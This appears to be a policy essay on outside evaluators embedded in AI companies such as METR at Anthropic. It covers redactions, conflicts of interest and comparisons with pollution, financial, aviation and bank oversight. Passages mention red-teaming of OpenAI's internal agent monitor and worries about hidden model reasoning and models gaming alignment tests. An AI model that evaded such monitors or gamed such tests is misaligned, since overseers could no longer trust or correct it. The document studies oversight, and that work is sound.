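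METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the average rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the study, so it was apparently not unanimous. AP (2026) reported the rate as twice that of a year earlier, which differs slightly from METR's comparison with the average over a longer period.

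METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now making two years of progress in one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI it would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

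These results concern well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer, and progress on vaguer work might be slower. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning that models already score so highly that a better one could score only slightly higher. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

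Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it could not describe some of the key intermediate measurements, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

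Anthropic also narrowed the study midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this in its report. Otherwise, readers might have assumed from the length of the study that METR had examined the division and found nothing wrong.

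### The public and private August reports

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

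METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, using figures in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.97 is close to METR's own estimate of 1.9, but it provides little independent support because Anthropic supplied the data behind both.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company privately thought the true figure was more likely below 2 than above it. But no measurement of this kind can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was confident the figure was below 2, when the company considered a figure of 2 or more plausible.

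METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a small difference in wording could matter. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers have less reason to ask about a company's next precautions if it says it is below a threshold than if it says it may have reached it.

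Only someone with both versions could have found this discrepancy. Unlike a redaction marked with a black bar, a public summary that is more confident than the private evidence gives readers no visible sign of the difference.

### What readers can check after a redaction

Disclosing a redaction helps readers interpret an assessment, though less than seeing the evidence would. Suppose an assessor has ten measurements, six that suggest fast progress and four that suggest slow progress, and concludes that progress is probably fast. The company removes five of the six fast results because they would help its competitors. Readers who don't know this see four slow results and one fast one, and may think the assessor has made a mistake. If the assessor says that the conclusion rests mainly on withheld measurements, readers can see why the published evidence doesn't match it, but they still have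 to trust the assessor's account of the five missing results.

Readers of the acceleration study can see how much the published estimate changes under other methods and compare it with outside tests of Anthropic's released models. They can also see from METR's list what kinds of evidence Anthropic removed, and judge whether its reason is believable. Details of better training algorithms would indeed be useful to a competitor.

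Readers can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. This is a serious gap because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence on which other experts might disagree, whereas if a redacted document had contained one clear number, they would only need to trust that METR had copied it accurately.

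Three measures could reduce that reliance without revealing the secrets. A second assessor with the same access could reach its own conclusion before seeing METR's. The full report could go to a body that can act on it, as Transluce's will go to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, though that committee is part of OpenAI's own structure. An assessor could also publish a hash of the complete report, so that readers could check the full text against it if it comes out years later.

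In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that conclusions based on opaque judgement are a poor foundation for safety standards. Cotra works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, but she wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that to develop one they need to see one another's evidence, not just a trusted assessor's verdict.

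### Access without evidence, and partial access that helped

Outside evaluators need more than access to a company. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. An assessor with a company laptop and a desk may be able to open thousands of files, but can't use them as evidence for or against a safety claim without knowing what the claim is, which records would contradict it, and whether those records are complete.

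Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

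Apollo builds each assessment around specific claims by the developer, then tries to verify or refute them. Its pilot at OpenAI follows this design. The design's main practical weakness, as the dispute over access shows, is that the company can agree to a broad claim and then supply records for only a small part of it.

An assessor can find mistakes in a company's claims without full access to the company. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

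Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's most important objection was to the overall argument, which considered the danger of AI taking over research completely but not the possibility that it could greatly accelerate research well before then.

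METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that the model was incapable of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of those areas. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without that later evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and reviewed both the original and the planned changes.

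METR needed only to read documents and ask questions to find these faults, because it was checking a written argument against its evidence. This method is much weaker at finding problems that the company has left out of the argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

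Evaluators with closer access can test a company's safeguards directly. According to METR's list of publications, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. A planned second assessment of the monitoring could check the repairs.

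In all these reviews, the companies and METR both considered the risks low or moderate, so honest findings did not require anyone to cancel a valuable product. It is still unknown whether a company would be as willing to show its evidence when a review might stop a launch.

### Assessors as a security risk

Every outsider who can read a company's secrets is another person a thief could deceive, bribe or hack. METR had two notable security incidents in the first eight months of 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to public AI models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. The attacks show that evaluators are already targets, and a group with deep access to several AI companies would be a much more valuable target.

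METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a breach at METR or a careless conversation could expose one company's methods to the other. Anthropic said it redacted the acceleration study because of a similar concern, but redaction protects only the published report, since METR's staff still know what they saw.

Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the material on their own premises and equipment. Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware and workspace, and OpenAI will give Transluce devices to use on site. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest before they start work.

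These precautions also limit the evaluator. An evaluator who can use only the company's computers may find it harder to run independent tools or keep a separate copy of important evidence. The company might also see which files the evaluator opens and learn what the evaluator suspects. Transluce has negotiated the right to use some of its own tools on the models it examines. For the most sensitive questions, an evaluator could also ask for a log of when company staff viewed the evaluator's activity, and keep a fingerprint of that log outside the company.

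## Who appoints, pays and empowers the assessor

Embedded evaluators can learn a great deal about an AI company, but so far companies have chosen their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften bad news. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and in one of them economists tested a remedy in a randomised trial.

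### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures its air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. The system was strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

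The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently making up at least part of their data.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. A random half kept the old system. At the other half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these repeat readings *backchecks*. In the second year, pay depended on how closely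 an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file a false report, which implies a rate of about 6 per cent. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

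Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the auditors' incentives caused the difference, rather than the researchers happening to pick more honest people.

The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and backchecks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won the auditor more business. They also have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

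The Gujarat trial is a warning about new AI rules that let companies choose their own auditors. Illinois will require companies to hire an auditor, and the White House Accord has them do so voluntarily. Both follow the basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors may be under less pressure to cut prices than those in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and some, such as METR, charge nothing. But an evaluator who wants access next year could still lose it by displeasing the company.

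Backchecks would suit some claims about AI better than others. A second assessor could draw a new sample of agent runs and check whether the monitor received them. A judgement about whether a model is likely to deceive people would be much harder to repeat, because no instrument measures that. The factories in Gujarat also had a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. They presumably reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more accurate reports.

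### Inspections of financial audits

Companies in the United States also choose and pay their financial auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee these auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that this body decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

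The oversight body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), publishes its inspection results. In 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

These rates show that qualified auditors with detailed standards often fail to meet them. The public knows this only because somebody inspects the auditors' work, and AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Accounts can also be accurate even if the auditor did too little work, so the figures don't mean that 39 per cent of company accounts were wrong. Nor do they show how many of the failures happened because the client was paying.

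### Certification work at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and, from 2009, also selected them. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

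The 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, MCAS, which could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. It did so in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

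The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of the respondents, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people doing this work and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

Delegation was only one cause of the crashes, and aircraft certified in similar ways have had excellent safety records. But vital information failed to reach the regulator even though Boeing's certification staff were company employees. An evaluator with employee-like access to an AI company could have the same problem if reporting bad news puts the arrangement at risk.

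### What bank examiners see and can do

Federal examiners work year-round inside the largest US banks. They read loan files, internal audit reports and papers prepared for the board, and question staff about them. The banks don't choose their examiners and can't dismiss them. National banks pay for their supervision, but the regulator sets the fees.

By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can subpoena documents, order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, impose fines and ban individuals from the industry. Obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department for prosecution.

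Most of what examiners find stays secret. A bank is not allowed to publish even the rating its examiners give it. Secrecy reduces the risk that a critical finding will frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and makes it easier for the bank to be frank. The law also lets a bank show its examiners confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. But secrecy also means outsiders can rarely judge the examiners' work until a bank fails.

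### Too few supervisors, and supervisors who acted too late

The effect of bank supervision is hard to measure because regulators give more attention to riskier banks. An unusually clean test came in 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. They had almost 500 thrifts to oversee.

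*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in these states with others under the same regulations. The thrifts with little supervision raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew much faster and used accounting tricks to make their finances look stronger. More of them later failed, and their failures cost taxpayers more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

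Similar commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, did not show the same pattern, which is evidence against a weak local economy as the cause of these failures. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that the additional risk-taking stopped after examiners and supervisors arrived from other parts of the country two years later. Together, these findings make a strong case that the missing supervisors were the cause.

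The study is weaker evidence about evaluators who have no legal powers. The Dallas supervisors usually tried to persuade a thrift to fix a problem and left formal orders to officials in Washington, but the thrifts knew that an order could follow. An AI company that ignores an embedded evaluator faces bad publicity at most, unless a law or contract gives the evaluator more power.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access and legal powers, but they acted too slowly. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's review, published seven weeks later, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022.

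In the summer of 2022, supervisors lowered the bank's management rating and began drafting an agreement that would have required it to fix some of its problems. The bank failed before they finished it. The review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also criticised supervisors for not making the bank act sooner. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

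An AI evaluator could fail in much the same way if it recommends further study in each report while the company trains a more capable model. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what it will do after an adverse finding and how long it has to respond.

### How far the banking comparison holds

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. In October, Anthropic also compared METR's team to resident bank examiners.

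| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A government agency assigns them | Anthropic chose METR |
| Power to compel | Legal right to records and testimony | Access by agreement |
| Who can end the arrangement | The bank can't | Anthropic can withdraw its consent |
| Sanctions | Orders, fines and bans | Public criticism, subject to some redactions |
| Staffing | Dozens or more at the largest banks | Six people |
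| Standards | Banking law and detailed rules, with room for judgement | Mostly Anthropic's own policies and METR's methods |

The comparison reasonably describes where the evaluators sit and how much they may see. It fails on appointment, legal power, revocability and sanctions, which determine what happens when the company disagrees with the evaluators.

METR's team may be less outnumbered at Anthropic than federal examiners were at JPMorgan Chase. The New York Times counted about 110 examiners inside the bank in 2012, when the bank had roughly 260,000 employees, or one examiner for about every 2,400. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, an assumed figure, METR's team would have one person for every 830. But a bank examiner can rely on standard reports and decades of established methods, while METR is still working out what to measure. Even 110 examiners can miss a great deal. According to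 the Times, none of them worked in the office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its conclusions. Publication is also its only real sanction, so a redaction weakens METR more than secrecy weakens an examiner who can issue an order. If Anthropic removes an embarrassing fact from a report, METR has no other way to make the company respond to it.

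### The dispute over METR's independence

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implausible. SE Gyges objects first to METR's personal ties with AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

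METR's ties to OpenAI have also drawn criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR says that he joined after the investigation had ended, but a job that a spouse might take could still influence an investigator. Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community is small and that people from these companies are well qualified to evaluate models.

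SE Gyges's financial objections are weaker. METR accepts free access to AI models from the companies it assesses, and SE Gyges values that access in the millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits this is unproven.

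METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It says that it relies on donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and uses its reports on companies to disclose any that remain. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. If that total includes the RAND grant, the grant makes up about a seventh of it. The $400,000 of computing that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face inquiry is equal to less than 1 per cent of the total. METR could probably survive without the grant or the computing, but it needs AI companies' permission to work inside them.

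Readers need to know whether the people who wrote a particular report had a conflict of interest and what METR did about it, so disclosing ties in general terms is not enough. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would resolve part of the dispute cheaply, but it would not give METR more power over Anthropic.

SE Gyges also says that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can remove it if it becomes a nuisance. The second point is more serious. SE Gyges also accuses Amodei of lying to sabotage regulation, and METR of complicity for not correcting him. The differences between METR and a bank regulator are real, but they don't show what Amodei intended. Before this dispute, METR had also published a relevant correction, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which said that it had not meant to claim that it audited anything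 or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR now has much closer access to Anthropic, so it would help readers if METR said whether this is still its position.

METR showed some independence in November when it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below an early-warning threshold, though no launch depended on the answer. But when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk report on misalignment for METR in October, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led to only minor changes, which didn't affect the conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a draft, because the writers know about it. Anthropic gave up the veto under its newer arrangement with METR. This is an improvement, but no law prevents Anthropic from asking for the veto back.

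### Why companies might let evaluators in before a law requires it

The main argument for voluntary access is that evaluators may otherwise have no access for now. In September, Curi reported a consensus that Washington was unlikely to act quickly on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a law more likely, but passing and implementing one would still take time. Evaluators who start now can examine models that companies are already using.

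Voluntary work can also show lawmakers what to require. Cotra wants evaluators' evidence published so that researchers can develop standards. Cotra adds that publication would let outside scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Those scientists could then do some of what an audit inspector does, but only as far as the company allows publication. Cotra acknowledges that even the detailed Hugging Face report omitted the investigators' prompts and code.

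Financial auditing developed in roughly this order. According to the economist George Benston, more than 80 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors in 1926, several years before federal law required audits. Congress acted after the crash of 1929, so this also suggests that voluntary checks can last a long time without becoming compulsory.

Henry Papadatos, executive director of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency efforts were good but depended on their goodwill, which he considered not enough. Voluntary access could delay a law if companies point to it as proof that they don't need one. Anthropic could reduce this risk with a contract that fixes METR's access for several years and limits the reasons for ending it. SE Gyges similarly suggests that Anthropic could have given an auditor enforceable oversight powers.

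Companies can also voluntarily give access to more than one evaluator. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's by that standard, because Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic may account for only a small share of its revenue, but a critical report could still strain the partnership.

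### Assessors who also supply monitoring tools

An assessor's business can create a conflict of interest even when nobody pays for the assessment. Apollo Research advertises its monitoring tool, Watcher, on the same website where it argues for embedded evaluators. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo has to judge whether anyone could detect a model's hidden reasoning. If OpenAI used Watcher to detect that reasoning, Apollo would be assessing its own product.

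The conflict might also lead Apollo to exaggerate the weaknesses of a monitoring system it did not make, because a company that sells monitoring tools benefits when customers worry about poor monitoring. Transluce is a nonprofit, but it could have a milder version of the same conflict if it assesses a company's use of Docent, which Transluce makes.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar conflict. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then restricted the services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. AI evaluators could adopt a simple version of this rule by refusing to assess any monitoring system that includes their own product. They could also disclose which AI companies are their customers.

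A complete ban on assessors selling tools would exclude people who build monitors from assessment work, and few others know as much about how monitors fail. For a sensitive claim about monitoring, a company could let a toolmaker advise on how to test the system while a different organisation runs the tests and writes the conclusion.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the competing accounts of the dismissals.

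OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or connect the dismissals to METR. It also denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

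Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable. The three say in a joint letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its business interests.

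These accounts may all be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company rules forbid, and a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove a critic. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI has reason to protect its secrets and its former employees' privacy, but it could show the evidence to a neutral reviewer without publishing it.

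The three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and signed a new agreement with METR in November. OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrow, but that is not evidence that the dismissals led to those terms.

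Whatever OpenAI's reasons, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Written rules on what employees may share would help honest staff avoid mistakes and make it harder for a manager to invent a breach afterwards. Airlines have a related safeguard, a gatekeeper who calls pilots in confidence about flight data.

AI staff who speak to a private evaluator lack the legal protection that bank employees have when they speak to their regulator. Federal law bans a bank from firing an employee for telling its regulator about a possible violation of the law. California's SB 53 protects certain AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or some people within their own company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.
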